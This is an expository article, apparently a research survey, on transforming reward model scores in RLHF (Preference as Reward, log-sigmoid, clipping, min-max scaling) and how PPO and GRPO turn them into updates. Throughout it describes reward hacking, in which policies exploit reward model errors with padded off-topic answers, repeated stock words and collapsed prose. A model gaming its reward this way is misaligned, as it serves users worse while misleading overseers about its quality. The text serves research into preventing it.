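# Rank, pairwise and bounded transforms of reward model scores in group-based reinforcement learning

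## How a group of scored responses becomes a policy update

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on judgements of its own responses. The model being trained, called the policy, generates a response to a prompt. A second network, the reward model, gives the response a numerical score, and the training algorithm adjusts the policy to make high-scoring responses more likely. In group-based RLHF, the policy generates several responses to the same prompt, and the algorithm raises or lowers the probability of each one according to how its score compares with the other scores.

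For mathematics and code, developers have largely moved to rewards that a program can check, such as a correct final answer or a passed unit test. Counselling, fiction and most other open-ended writing cannot be checked this way, and Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026) argue in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* that learned reward models remain valuable there. But learned scores contain errors, and long training pushes the policy toward responses that the reward model scores too highly. Engineers therefore often alter the scores before the training algorithm receives them. The effect of an alteration depends on what the score means and how the algorithm uses it to update the policy.

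### What a reward model's score means

The training data for a reward model are pairs. A person (or another model) reads two responses to one prompt and marks the better one. The Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952, links those choices to scores:

P(a beats b) = sigmoid(r_a − r_b), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here r_a and r_b are the scores of responses a and b, and the sigmoid turns their difference into a probability. Training adjusts the network to make the recorded choices as likely as possible. Each pair contributes a loss of −log sigmoid(r_preferred − r_rejected), which is larger when the rejected response has the higher score. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the score difference as the log odds that a labeller will prefer one response to the other. Equal scores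 mean an even chance, a lead of 1 means about 73 per cent, and a lead of 3.8 means about 98 per cent.

The formula uses only differences between scores, so adding 10 to the score of every response to a prompt changes none of the predicted probabilities. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) proves the general case, that any function of the prompt alone can be added to the score and will cancel. *Poolwise* (2026) explains that such a shift also leaves the training loss, the accuracy on pairs and the ranking within a prompt unchanged. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) proves that even with more data, the estimate converges to the real reward only up to an additive constant.

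A score of 6.0 is high or low only relative to the scores of other responses to the same prompt. Ouyang and colleagues set the zero by convention, adding a bias so that demonstrations written by their labellers averaged 0. Because that bias is one constant for the whole dataset, each prompt still has its own arbitrary offset. The offset matters little as long as the algorithm only compares responses within a prompt, but it matters a good deal once someone applies a function that bends at a fixed score, because it then determines where on the bend a response falls.

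The differences between scores are imperfect too. Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, report that their reward model orders about 70 per cent of test pairs correctly, and Baldo and colleagues report about 78 per cent for theirs. Part of the shortfall is presumably disagreement among people, since two annotators in the study by Fu and colleagues agreed on only 78 per cent of 200 comparisons, and the rest is reward model error that a policy can learn to exploit.

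### From scores to advantages

Shao, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *DeepSeekMath*, introduced Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), the algorithm from which most group-based training now descends. For each prompt the current policy samples a group of G responses. Shao and colleagues used 64; Baldo and colleagues used 16, Fu and colleagues 5. The reward model scores them all, and the algorithm computes for each response an advantage, the signed weight with which the update makes that response more or less likely:

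A_i = (r_i − group mean) / group standard deviation

Every token of response i receives the same z-score advantage, A_i. For each token, the algorithm divides its probability under the updated policy by its probability under the policy that generated it, multiplies this ratio by A_i, and adjusts the weights to increase the result. A clip removes the incentive to push the ratio outside a narrow band around 1 (0.8 to 1.2 in the runs of Fu and colleagues). This restrains how far one batch can move the policy, but it doesn't correct errors in the scores.

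Subtracting the group mean also removes any constant the reward model adds to every score for a prompt, so it doesn't matter here that the scores have no fixed zero point. Shao and colleagues similarly observe that a group-relative advantage suits a reward model trained on comparisons between responses to the same question.

*Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) drops the division by the standard deviation, which leaves the mean-centred advantage, r_i − group mean, because that division gives extra weight to prompts on which all the responses score nearly alike. The paper also removes a division by response length from GRPO's loss. That division penalises a long bad response less per token than a short one, so responses can grow longer for reasons unrelated to the reward model. It therefore makes sense to check the loss before attributing rising length to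 a faulty reward model.

Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues brought REINFORCE Leave-One-Out (RLOO) to language models in *Back to Basics* (2024). RLOO subtracts from each response's score the mean of the other G − 1 scores in the group. Because the baseline excludes the response's own score, the gradient estimate is unbiased (Nathan Lambert, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, 2025). *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a survey of the field, shows that the leave-one-out advantage equals the mean-centred one times G/(G − 1). For a group of eight the factor is 8/7, which has the same effect as a somewhat larger learning rate, so the two methods differ only slightly in practice.

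Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), the older standard algorithm, uses a critic instead of a group. The critic is a network that reads a partial response and predicts the return, meaning the reward still to come. The advantage of a token then depends on how far the outcome exceeds the critic's prediction. Shao and colleagues omit the critic because it is usually about as large as the policy, and because the reward model usually scores only the last token, which makes accurate predictions at every earlier token hard to learn. This difference matters because much of the evidence for altered scores comes from PPO. Fu and colleagues hypothesise that very large rewards destabilise the critic. If so, bounding the reward can improve a PPO run by steadying the critic, but GRPO has no critic to steady.

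Most of these methods can also include a KL penalty, which grows with the KL divergence between the policy and its starting model. PPO implementations usually subtract it from the reward token by token, while GRPO adds it to the loss. Liu and colleagues describe the penalty as a way to keep the policy near the responses that the reward model was trained to score accurately. Programs that check answers do not become less accurate as the policy moves away from its starting model, so developers of reasoning models often omit the penalty.

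### The signature of exploitation

Exploitation, also called reward hacking or overoptimization, means raising the raw score (the reward model's unaltered output) through the reward model's errors while real quality stalls or falls. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) uses a stricter definition, under which increasing the measured reward must lower the true reward. *Multi-Reward Hacking* (Li, Woo and colleagues, 2026) restates a formal definition by Skalse and colleagues, under which a reward is hackable if it and the true reward rank some pair of policies in opposite orders.

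Researchers can't observe the true reward directly, so they check whether the raw score keeps rising during training while an outside judgement falls. That judgement may come from human raters, a benchmark, or a judge model not used in training. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, studied this pattern in a synthetic setting, with a fixed "gold" reward model in place of human annotators. As the policy moved away from its starting point, the gold score rose and later declined.

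Recent runs with ordinary reward models show the same pattern. Baldo and colleagues trained a 35-billion-parameter model on clinical counselling for 200 steps. The raw score rose steadily, while the score on MindEval, a benchmark of simulated counselling conversations rated from 1 to 6, peaked at 3.69 and ended at 3.37. Ratings of the same conversations by two other judge models also peaked early and then declined, so a quirk of one judge is an unlikely explanation. In creative writing, their benchmark score fell from 58.9 to 54.8 out of 100. Fu and colleagues used an evaluation win rate, the share of test prompts on which an outside judge prefers the trained model's response to the baseline's. Under GRPO with Llama3.1-8B, the win rate fell from about 0.68 to 0.52 between roughly step 1,700 and step 4,200, while the raw score rose throughout. With Qwen3-4B-Base and the same algorithm, the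 two measures showed no sustained divergence, so a run of ordinary length does not always reach the stage where the raw score rises and quality falls.

The pattern can also occur without a preference model. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) rewarded a policy for meeting written criteria on medical questions. An outside score peaked at 31.2 per cent near step 240 and then declined, while the training score kept rising to 72 per cent.

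In a PPO run by Fu and colleagues, a user asks for help comparing the price of a trip to the Caribbean with the price of a trip to Las Vegas. The policy cheerfully agrees and describes beaches, snorkelling, spas, golf and horse riding at length, but never compares the prices. Its response is fluent, long and on the general subject. Those features probably correlated with being the better response in many training pairs, and the policy learned to produce them without answering the question.

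Other exploits show up only across many responses. After Baldo and colleagues trained on the raw score alone, about 60 per cent of the counselling replies began with "Okay", up from almost none, and nearly every story contained the word "galactic". The problem is the repetition, so a reader who inspects one reply at a time would find nothing wrong.

The KL penalty is the standard way to limit this, and the evidence for it is mixed. In PPO runs by Fu and colleagues, raising its coefficient from 0.01 to 0.1 lowered the raw score and improved the win rate. Gao and colleagues found that, at a given KL divergence, the penalty raised the raw score but did not measurably improve the gold score. The two findings are compatible if the penalty mostly stops the policy earlier along the same path. That would still be useful, although ending the run sooner might work as well. Any change to the scores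 might likewise help only by stopping the policy earlier.

### A group of eight

In this example, a group of eight responses has raw scores of 1.0, 1.2, 1.4, 1.6, 1.8, 2.0, 2.2 and 6.0. The reward model has the first seven in roughly the right order, but the last is an exploit, similar to the Caribbean reply. With a gap of 3.8 between the exploit and the runner-up, the model predicts that a labeller would choose the exploit 98 times in 100.

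The mean is 2.15 and the population standard deviation, which divides by eight, is about 1.50. The last column of the table gives the z-scores the seven honest responses would have received in a group of their own.

| Raw score | Mean-centred | Leave-one-out | Z-score | Z-score without the exploit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | −1.15 | −1.31 | −0.77 | −1.50 |
| 1.2 | −0.95 | −1.09 | −0.63 | −1.00 |
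| 1.4 | −0.75 | −0.86 | −0.50 | −0.50 |
| 1.6 | −0.55 | −0.63 | −0.37 | 0.00 |
| 1.8 | −0.35 | −0.40 | −0.23 | 0.50 |
| 2.0 | −0.15 | −0.17 | −0.10 | 1.00 |
| 2.2 | 0.05 | 0.06 | 0.03 | 1.50 |
| 6.0 | 3.85 | 4.40 | 2.56 | – |

The exploit receives about 99 per cent of the positive weight in the group. The advantage of the best honest response, which scored 2.2, drops from 1.50 to 0.03. The advantage of the one that scored 2.0 goes from clearly positive to slightly negative. One bad score therefore makes the policy learn the exploit and stop learning from the differences among the honest responses.

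The exploit's share of the positive weight is the same in each column because, within a group, the three advantage formulas differ only by a constant factor. Using the sample standard deviation, which divides by seven, lowers the exploit's advantage from 2.56 to 2.40 but also leaves the proportions unchanged. Changing the proportions requires changing the scores before computing the advantages.

### Three transforms and three curves

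Practitioners transform reward model scores in three main ways. Sigmoid squashing subtracts the score of a reference response, written by the model before reinforcement learning, from each response's score and passes the difference through a sigmoid, so that beyond some point a higher raw score adds almost nothing to the reward. Ranking keeps only the order of the scores within the group. Pairwise judging has a model compare the group's responses two at a time and sets each response's reward to the share of its comparisons that it wins.

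Squashing and ranking both keep the eight responses in the same order, with the exploit on top, but they can change how much the policy gains from the exploit. A pairwise judge can rank the exploit lower if the judge does not share the reward model's error.

Judging whether any of this limits exploitation requires three curves, but a training dashboard often shows only one of them. The first is the raw score, which an engineer can still log after a transform even when the algorithm no longer uses it. The second is the transformed reward, which the algorithm receives. The third is a judgement from outside the training loop.

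The transformed reward can level off because of the transform itself, even if the policy is still changing. If a policy's lead over the reference response grows from 4 to 8, the squashed reward rises only from 0.982 to 0.9997, which looks flat on a plot. The average rank can't change at all, since eight responses without ties have an average rank of 4.5 at every step, whatever the policy has learned. The transformed reward can therefore look flat while the raw score is still rising and outside evaluations are getting worse.

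A better result on an outside evaluation at a given training step is stronger evidence that a transform helps, but the transform may only have delayed the harm. If it shrinks the updates, the policy changes more slowly and takes longer to reach the stage where further training makes its responses worse. Evidence of more than a delay would be a higher peak in the outside evaluation, or better results when policies are compared at the same distance from their starting model.

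## Squashing the score against a reference response

The sigmoid that turns score differences into predicted preferences is also a natural way to bound a score. Fu and colleagues' method, Preference as Reward (PAR), rewards a response with the reward model's estimate of the probability that a labeller would prefer it to a response from the starting model.

### Preference as Reward step by step

For each prompt, the procedure has four steps:

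1. Sample M reference responses from the model as it was before reinforcement learning.
2. Score them with the reward model to get the reference scores, r_ref,1 to r_ref,M.
3. Score the policy's response with the same reward model and subtract each reference score from the result.
4. Pass each difference through the sigmoid and average the M values.

transformed reward = (1/M) × Σ sigmoid(r − r_ref,m)

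Neither the starting model nor the reward model changes during the run, so a team can do the first two steps once, before training.

With one reference, the transformed reward is the predicted probability that the response beats the reference. With several, it is the expected share of references that the response beats. Subtracting the reference score r_ref from the response's score r removes the prompt's arbitrary offset, so the sigmoid is steepest at the same point for every prompt, where the response has a predicted even chance of beating one from the starting model.

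If a single reference response scores 1.6, the worst honest response in the earlier group of eight, with a raw score of 1.0, gets a squashed reward of 0.35. The best honest response, at 2.2, gets 0.65, and the exploit, at 6.0, gets 0.99. On the raw scale, the exploit leads the best honest response by 3.8, more than three times the spread among the honest responses. After squashing, it leads by 0.34, and the spread is 0.29.

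With several references, PAR averages the sigmoids of the response's leads over each reference, rather than taking the sigmoid of the average lead. If two references score 0 and 4, a response that scores 4 earns (0.98 + 0.50) / 2 = 0.74, whereas the sigmoid of its average lead would be 0.88. Widely spread references make the curve more gradual, because a large lead over a weak reference can't make up for only matching a strong one.

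Before squashing, Fu and colleagues' implementation also subtracts 0.01 from the raw score for every token beyond 300, so a 500-token response loses 2 points. If this lowers its lead over the reference from 1 to −1, the transformed reward drops by 0.46, but if it lowers the lead from 6 to 4, the reward drops by less than 0.02. A length penalty inside the sigmoid is therefore weakest for the responses with the highest scores, which are the most likely to be exploits. Subtracting the penalty after squashing might work better.

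### The log-sigmoid and other bounding functions

Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, start from what the trained policy should look like. They call a response good if a labeller would prefer it to a chosen reference. The policy they aim for produces the starting model's responses, reweighted by the chance that each one is good. Training that maximises the average reward minus β times the KL divergence, where β is the KL coefficient, has a known optimum:

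optimal probability of y ∝ starting probability of y × exp(reward of y / β)

If the reward is the logarithm of the chance that y is good, the exponential undoes the logarithm, and the optimum is the intended policy, with 1/β controlling how strongly it favours good responses. That gives the log-sigmoid-centred transform:

transformed reward = log sigmoid(r − r_ref)

| Lead over the reference | Sigmoid (PAR) | Log-sigmoid | tanh |
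|---|---|---|---|
| −8 | 0.0003 | −8.00 | −1.000 |
| −4 | 0.018 | −4.02 | −0.999 |
| −2 | 0.119 | −2.13 | −0.964 |
| 0 | 0.500 | −0.69 | 0.000 |
| 2 | 0.881 | −0.13 | 0.964 |
| 4 | 0.982 | −0.02 | 0.999 |
| 8 | 0.9997 | −0.0003 | 1.000 |

Well above the reference, the sigmoid and the log-sigmoid are nearly the same curve, shifted by 1. Both are within roughly e^(−lead) of their maximum, where the lead is the response's score minus the reference's. Well below the reference, the sigmoid flattens again, so a poor response and a disastrous one both get a reward near 0, while the log-sigmoid approaches a straight line that falls without limit. The log-sigmoid therefore keeps penalizing responses more as they get worse, which is useful if the reward model measures harmlessness. But it bounds rewards only from above, so a single terrible response can still get a reward of −8 or −20.

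The logarithm is also useful for combining rewards. Adding two log-sigmoid rewards, one for helpfulness and one for harmlessness, gives the log of the probability that the response is good on both counts, provided that the two judgements are independent given the prompt and response. Wang and colleagues compare a response that beats the reference with probability 0.9 on each property with one that does so with probability 0.45 on helpfulness and 0.99 on harmlessness. The two responses have the same total raw score. Under the summed log-sigmoid, with a KL coefficient of 1, the optimal policy favours the balanced response by a factor of about 1.8.

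The hyperbolic tangent, tanh, is a rescaled and shifted sigmoid: tanh(z) = 2 × sigmoid(2z) − 1. Replacing the sigmoid with tanh therefore doubles both the multiplier on z and the range of the reward. The wider range halves the relative weight of the KL penalty unless the team also doubles the penalty's coefficient.

Clipping cuts the score off at a limit. The simplest limit is a fixed ceiling, such as the min(r, 5.0) that Fu and colleagues used in one run. Lowering the ceiling reduced exploitation in their PPO experiments. But scores have an arbitrary offset for each prompt, so a single ceiling may clip every response to one prompt and none to another. Fu and colleagues' main clipping baseline instead keeps the score within one running standard deviation of the running mean. As the policy learns to score higher, the mean and the ceiling both rise, so the reward is bounded at each step but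 not over the whole run.

Running min-max scaling subtracts the lowest score seen so far and divides by the range between the lowest and the highest. The result lies between 0 and 1, but the scaling is linear, so a one-point gain in score raises the reward by the same amount at the top of the range as in the middle. In PPO, min-max scaling changes the balance between the reward and the KL penalty. If scores have ranged over 20 points, a KL coefficient of 0.005 on the scaled reward has the same optimum as a coefficient of 0.1 on the raw score. A single extreme score can permanently widen the range, which makes the differences between later rewards smaller.

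### Where to centre, how steep and how many references

Both research teams tested their transforms without a reference for each prompt. Fu and colleagues found that an uncentred sigmoid did much worse than PAR with a single reference. Wang and colleagues applied the log-sigmoid to the raw score, in effect setting the reference to 0 for every prompt, and got worse results than with no transform. Centring without the log-sigmoid left their results unchanged, as expected from the formula for the optimum, where a constant added to every reward for a prompt cancels.

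Choosing how high to set the reference is harder. PAR uses ordinary samples from the starting model, so the typical lead is near zero at the start of training, where the sigmoid is steepest. For helpfulness, Wang and colleagues set the reference higher, at the 85th percentile of the starting model's scores for the prompt. They estimate this percentile by sampling 64 responses per prompt, training one small predictor for the mean score and another for the standard deviation, and assuming a normal distribution. For harmlessness, they use a stock refusal like "I can't answer that". They advise choosing a good reference that the model can reach and where the reward model's predictions are still meaningful.

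If the reference score is too low, the policy passes it early, and both the sigmoid and the log-sigmoid saturate before the responses are much better. If it is too high, the log-sigmoid is nearly linear, and training proceeds as if on the raw score. The plain sigmoid is nearly flat far below the reference, so the policy gets almost no signal until it samples a response that scores close to the reference. Fu and colleagues tested a similar case with a sigmoid three times as steep and shifted to the right by 3. Its win rate was lower at first, and exploitation appeared later in the run, even though the function is bounded like PAR. Most of the increase in reward comes around a lead of 3 over the reference, where the reward model gives a 95 per cent probability that the policy's response is better, and that probability may be too high.

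Only the standard sigmoid returns the reward model's own probability that a response beats the reference. It maps a lead of 1 to 0.73. Doubling the steepness raises this to 0.88 and tripling it gives 0.95, which overstates the reward model's confidence. A steeper curve also saturates at a smaller lead, while a gentler one leaves more reward available for high scores. Fu and colleagues tried steeper sigmoids, tanh and a polynomial approximation, and the difference they stress is that centred versions beat uncentred ones. A team that standardises its reward model's scores before squashing them also changes the steepness, perhaps without meaning to.

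The number of references mattered least, since runs with one to ten references had similar raw scores and win rates throughout training. PAR uses ten by default. A single reference gives a noisy zero point for each prompt, but the noise presumably averages out over thousands of prompts. These were PPO runs with a 2-billion-parameter model, and a team has more reason to sample a few extra references if its starting model's responses to the same prompt vary widely in quality.

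### The PPO experiments

Fu and colleagues ran their main comparison on Gemma2-2B, a small open model from Google, using about 33,000 training examples from UltraFeedback-Binarized, a public preference dataset. They first fine-tuned the model on the preferred responses for two epochs (passes through the data). They used the fine-tuned model as the starting policy, the source of reference responses and the baseline for evaluation. They then trained the policy with PPO for one epoch, with a KL coefficient of 0.005, and measured its win rate ten times during training. DeepSeek-V3 judged each pair of responses in both orders.

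The table gives win rates on AlpacaEval 2.0, a public set of instructions, again with DeepSeek-V3 as judge and the starting policy as baseline. The length-controlled win rate adjusts for judges' tendency to favour longer responses. WARM changes the reward model instead of the score, here by averaging the weights of five separately trained reward models. The last column uses the checkpoint with the highest test-set win rate for each method.

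| Reward used in PPO | Win rate after one epoch (%) | Average length after one epoch | Win rate at best checkpoint (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 50.0 | 899 | 50.0 |
| Raw score | 0.1 | 2,008 | 70.5 |
| Running mean and standard deviation | 0.0 | 3,183 | 69.9 |
| Running clip | 0.0 | 3,096 | 70.6 |
| Log-sigmoid | 47.6 | 1,556 | 72.2 |
| WARM | 60.7 | 1,073 | 70.0 |
| Min-max | 67.0 | 1,159 | 69.0 |
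| PAR | 70.8 | 1,207 | 69.4 |

The policy trained on the raw score had collapsed by the end of the epoch. When asked for slides about chip design in aerospace and defence, it wrote about "captivating cosmic threads" and "celestial gardens". The policy trained with PAR maintained its quality, and the one trained with min-max came close.

The two linear transforms ended 67 points apart. Min-max scaling divides the score by its full range, which shrinks it much more than dividing by a standard deviation, so the KL penalty had more weight in the min-max run. That may be the whole reason the min-max run succeeded, since a larger KL coefficient also helped in the raw-score runs.

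In the last column, though, every method, including the raw score, reached between 69 and 72 per cent at its best checkpoint. PAR's best checkpoint on the test set did slightly worse on AlpacaEval than its final one, which suggests that differences of a point or two are noise. Training on the raw score and stopping at the right moment would therefore have produced a model about as good as PAR's. Fu and colleagues agree that PAR does not improve peak performance, and they expect exploitation to appear if training goes on long enough. They claim that PAR lengthens the period in which stopping gives a good model. This is useful because finding a narrow peak requires frequent outside evaluation.

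Their training curves support this. The runs on the raw, standardised, clipped and log-sigmoid scores all began to lose win rate once the raw score reached around 6.0. The PAR and min-max runs did not reach that score within the epoch. When Fu and colleagues extended the three best methods to a second epoch, min-max and WARM deteriorated and PAR kept the highest win rate. So PAR did more than delay the decline by a few hundred steps, but it is unknown whether it would still work at raw scores above 6.0, because it kept the policy below that level.

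Another measurement helps explain the threshold. Fu and colleagues compared the reward model's probability that the policy's responses beat the references with the win rate judged by DeepSeek-V3. Under all the score transforms, the two agreed fairly well up to a probability of about 0.8. Beyond that, the win rate fell while the reward model's probability kept rising. A probability of 0.8 corresponds to a score lead of only 1.4, where the sigmoid still has 64 per cent of its maximum slope. A policy that starts at 0.5 can still get two-fifths of its possible gain between 0.8 and 1. PAR reduces the incentive to raise scores in this unreliable region but does not remove it.

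These results all depend on model judges. The human check by Fu and colleagues covers 200 examples from HH-RLHF, Anthropic's dataset of helpfulness and harmlessness dialogues, with GPT-5-nano as the model judge. Because the two annotators often disagreed, no judge could have matched both closely. The check also used a different dataset and judge, so it provides little evidence about the DeepSeek-V3 figures in the table. The gap between PAR and min-max needs human confirmation, though a gap as large as the one between 0.1 and 70.8 per cent hardly does.

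### How much the KL coefficient matters

In principle, a bounded reward limits how far the optimal policy can exploit the reward model, while an unbounded score sets no such limit. When the reward lies between 0 and 1, the factor exp(reward / β) in the formula for the optimal policy lies between 1 and e^(1/β). Rescaling the probabilities to sum to 1 divides them by the average of this factor, which is at least 1. The optimal policy can therefore raise the probability of any response, or any class of responses, by at most a factor of e^(1/β).

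With β = 0.1 the limit is e^10, or about 22,000. An exploit that the starting model produces once in a million responses could reach at most about 2 per cent of responses, while one that it produces once in 10,000 could reach 100 per cent. With β = 0.005, the value that Fu and colleagues used, the limit is e^200, an 87-digit number, which is too large to matter in practice.

The same reasoning bounds the optimal policy's KL divergence from the starting model. The starting model's average reward against its own samples is 0.5, and no policy's reward can exceed 1. After the KL penalty is subtracted, the optimal policy must still do at least as well as the starting model, so β times its KL divergence can't exceed 0.5. The limit is therefore 5 nats (the unit of KL divergence with natural logarithms) at β = 0.1 and 100 nats at β = 0.005. In the harmlessness runs of Wang and colleagues, a policy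 trained on the raw score was already giving similar answers to different questions at about 14 nats.

The coefficient β also determines where saturation starts to matter. Going from a lead of 4 to a lead of 8 adds 0.018 to PAR's reward. At β = 0.1, the optimal policy favours the higher-scoring response by a factor of exp(0.18), about 1.2, where the raw score would give a factor of around 10^17. At β = 0.005 the factor is 34, so a strong incentive remains on what looks like the flat part of the curve. The incentive fades roughly when the preference probability passes 1 − β, because the reward still to be gained is then smaller than β. At β = 0.005, this threshold is 0.995, well past the 0.8 at which calibration failed.

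A real run stops long before it reaches the optimum, so these figures show the direction in which training pushes the policy rather than the result after one epoch. They still suggest that a team should report the KL coefficient along with the transform, and reconsider the coefficient when changing the scale of the reward.

### Two verdicts on the log-sigmoid

In the table above, the log-sigmoid ended below the starting policy, but Wang and colleagues had reported much better results with it. They trained PaLM-2-XXS, a small Google model, with PPO for 20,000 steps on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, using a reward model of 220 million parameters. They repeated this with several KL coefficients for each reward. At every KL divergence, two evaluators found that the log-sigmoid policies beat the starting model more often than the raw-score policies did. One evaluator was a larger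 reward model, which may share some errors with the small one because both were trained on the same preference data. The other was a prompted PaLM 2 model that was not trained on that data.

They also counted how often policies used two known shortcuts. Policies trained for helpfulness on the raw score increasingly formatted their answers as lists, and those trained for harmlessness told users to see a therapist, a doctor or a lawyer. Both shortcuts were much rarer after training on the log-sigmoid. Very high and very low scores also became rarer, as expected from a transform that gives more reward for improving a bad response than for improving a good one.

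The KL coefficient could account for much of the disagreement. For helpfulness, Wang and colleagues used coefficients from about 0.02 to 0.14 with the log-sigmoid, and even the lowest is four times the 0.005 that Fu and colleagues used. At 0.02, the optimal policy favours a response with a lead of 8 over one with a lead of 4 by a factor of about 2.4, compared with 35 at 0.005. The policy in Fu and colleagues' log-sigmoid run therefore had a much stronger incentive to keep increasing its lead.

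This doesn't explain why PAR did better at the same coefficient, but the position of the reference might. If the 85th percentile, which the log-sigmoid uses as its reference, lies 1.5 points above a typical reference response, then two responses that score 4 and 8 points above the typical one score only 2.5 and 6.5 points above the log-sigmoid's reference. At β = 0.005, this raises the factor between the two from 35 to about five million. A higher reference delays saturation, and with a weak KL penalty the delay can be harmful. Neither team varied the reference and the coefficient together, so this explanation is still a hypothesis.

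The log-sigmoid also had some success. Its best checkpoint had the highest win rate of any method, 72.2 per cent, and after a full epoch its win rate was 47.6 per cent, compared with 0.1 per cent for the raw score. On MT-Bench, where two-turn conversations are scored out of 10, its final policy got 4.82, compared with 4.56 for the starting policy and 5.06 for PAR. Its performance was declining when the run ended but had not collapsed.

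### What the variance theorems establish

Fu and colleagues support PAR with two theorems about variance, the random scatter that makes training unstable. If every token's reward lies between −1 and 1, the first theorem bounds the variance of the return at 1/(1 − γ)², where γ is the discount applied to later rewards. The bound is one million at γ = 0.999, the value in the current version of the paper, and infinite at γ = 1.0, the value in the January 2026 version.

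The bound is so loose because it allows for a large reward at every token, whereas in practice the transformed reward is given only at the last one. A quantity between 0 and 1 can't have a variance above 0.25, so apart from the KL penalty, the variance of the return is at most 0.25 whatever the value of γ. The intuition behind the theorem therefore holds, although the theorem doesn't prove it. The loss curves are better evidence than the theorem, since PAR's critic loss was visibly steadier than that of the raw-score run.

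The second theorem states that the sigmoid has the lowest variance among unbiased rewards when preferences are noisy. If a labeller prefers the policy's response with probability 0.88, one option is to give a reward of 1 when the labeller chooses it and 0 otherwise. Another is to give 0.88 every time, which has the same average but doesn't vary with the labeller's choice. The theorem is correct, but it assumes that the preference probability is the right thing to maximise. It doesn't compare the sigmoid with the raw score, tanh or the log-sigmoid, because they all have different averages.

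### Heavy-tailed errors

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) gives a stronger theoretical case for bounded rewards. It treats the raw score as the sum of true quality and an error, and examines whether a KL penalty can limit the error. The answer depends on how often extreme errors occur. As errors get larger, their probability shrinks at least exponentially in a light-tailed distribution, such as the normal, but more slowly than any exponential in a heavy-tailed one.

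If scores have heavy tails, a policy can reach any average score with almost no KL divergence from the starting model. It behaves like the starting model nearly all the time and very occasionally produces a response with an enormous score. Suppose that the starting model's chance of exceeding a score of t falls as 1/t³. A policy that scores above 1,000 in one response out of 100 gains at least 10 points on average, with a KL divergence of about 0.15. If it scores above 100,000 in one response out of 10,000, it gains the same 10 points with a KL divergence of about 0.002. As the high scores become larger and rarer, the KL penalty tends to zero while average quality stays the same. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law that a measure ceases to be a good measure once it becomes a target.

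A bounded reward prevents this, as Kwa and colleagues point out. If no response can earn more than 1, a response that appears once in 10,000 can add at most 0.0001 to the average. To gain more, the policy must produce the exploit often, which increases KL divergence. The bound has to apply to each response, as it does in PAR. Squashing the policy's average score would still let a rare, enormous score raise that average, and Kwa and colleagues show that near-optimal policies would then be no better than the starting model.

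It is doubtful that real reward models have heavy-tailed errors. Kwa and colleagues scored 16,000 responses from Llama 7B-chat with Starling 7B-alpha, an open reward model, and the scores looked roughly normal. They also searched for token sequences with extreme scores. The best scored 2.24, against an average of 0.33. Using it 1 per cent of the time would raise the average score by only about 0.02, but would add 13 nats of KL divergence because the sequence is so improbable. The search covered a tiny part of the possible sequences, and other reward models may behave differently.

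Light-tailed errors do not prevent ordinary exploitation. If errors were light-tailed and independent of quality, weakening the KL penalty should keep improving responses without limit, yet Gao and colleagues found that quality eventually declined. Kwa and colleagues think the errors are not independent of quality, because the features that earn undeserved points, such as padding or false confidence, also make responses worse. Bounding the reward does not remove this link between errors and quality.

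The paper discusses a toy policy that can adjust the quality of its responses, how often it exploits the reward model, and how extreme each exploit is. Squashing removes most of the benefit of making exploits more extreme, but a response that avoids the question and scores 4 points above the reference still gets a reward of 0.98. The policy can therefore keep raising its average reward by giving that kind of response to more prompts.

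Bounding can also discard information that matters. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a trading agent, which would have no incentive to account for very large gains or losses if its reward were capped. Chat responses are rarely that valuable, but they can be extremely harmful, and PAR gives a dangerous answer almost the same reward as a useless one.

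## What GRPO's rescaling does to a squashed score

The evidence for PAR so far comes from PPO. In GRPO, squashing still shrinks the differences between high-scoring responses, but dividing by the group's standard deviation enlarges them again.

### Four responses on the flat part of the curve

Suppose that late in training, the four responses in a group have raw scores of 6.0, 6.2, 6.4 and 6.6, all far above the reference response's score of 0.

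| Raw score | Sigmoid | Z-score of raw | Z-score of sigmoid | Mean-centred raw | Mean-centred sigmoid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6.0 | 0.9975 | −1.34 | −1.43 | −0.30 | −0.00059 |
| 6.2 | 0.9980 | −0.45 | −0.35 | −0.10 | −0.00015 |
| 6.4 | 0.9983 | 0.45 | 0.53 | 0.10 | 0.00022 |
| 6.6 | 0.9986 | 1.34 | 1.25 | 0.30 | 0.00052 |

The sigmoids span only 0.001, so as rewards they are practically equal. But their standard deviation is about 0.0004, compared with 0.22 for the raw scores. GRPO divides by this standard deviation, which gives z-scores close to those of the raw scores, so the policy moves toward the 6.6 response almost as strongly as it would without squashing. If the advantages are only mean-centred, squashing makes this push about 540 times weaker.

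Vojnovic and Yun (2025), in *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?*, note that adding a constant to every reward in a group, or multiplying them all by a positive number, leaves the z-score advantages unchanged. Over a short stretch of its tail, the sigmoid is close to a straight line, so it mostly shifts and shrinks the scores, and the rescaling cancels both. Moving further up the curve barely changes the z-scores either. Far above the reference, the gap between a response's reward and the maximum is about e^(−lead), so if all four leads grow by 6, every difference between rewards shrinks by the same factor of about 400 and the z-scores stay the same to two decimal places.

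GRPO's rescaling completely cancels linear transforms of the score. Running min-max scaling came close to PAR in the PPO experiments, but in GRPO it gives each response the same advantage as the raw score would, as long as the whole group shares one minimum and one maximum. The same is true of standardising by a running mean and standard deviation, and of subtracting a reference score without squashing the result. Using any of these transforms in GRPO therefore changes the plotted reward but has almost no other effect.

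### The constant in the denominator

Implementations add a small constant to the standard deviation to avoid dividing by zero when all rewards in a group are identical. The constant also limits the rescaling, because advantages shrink once the standard deviation falls well below it.

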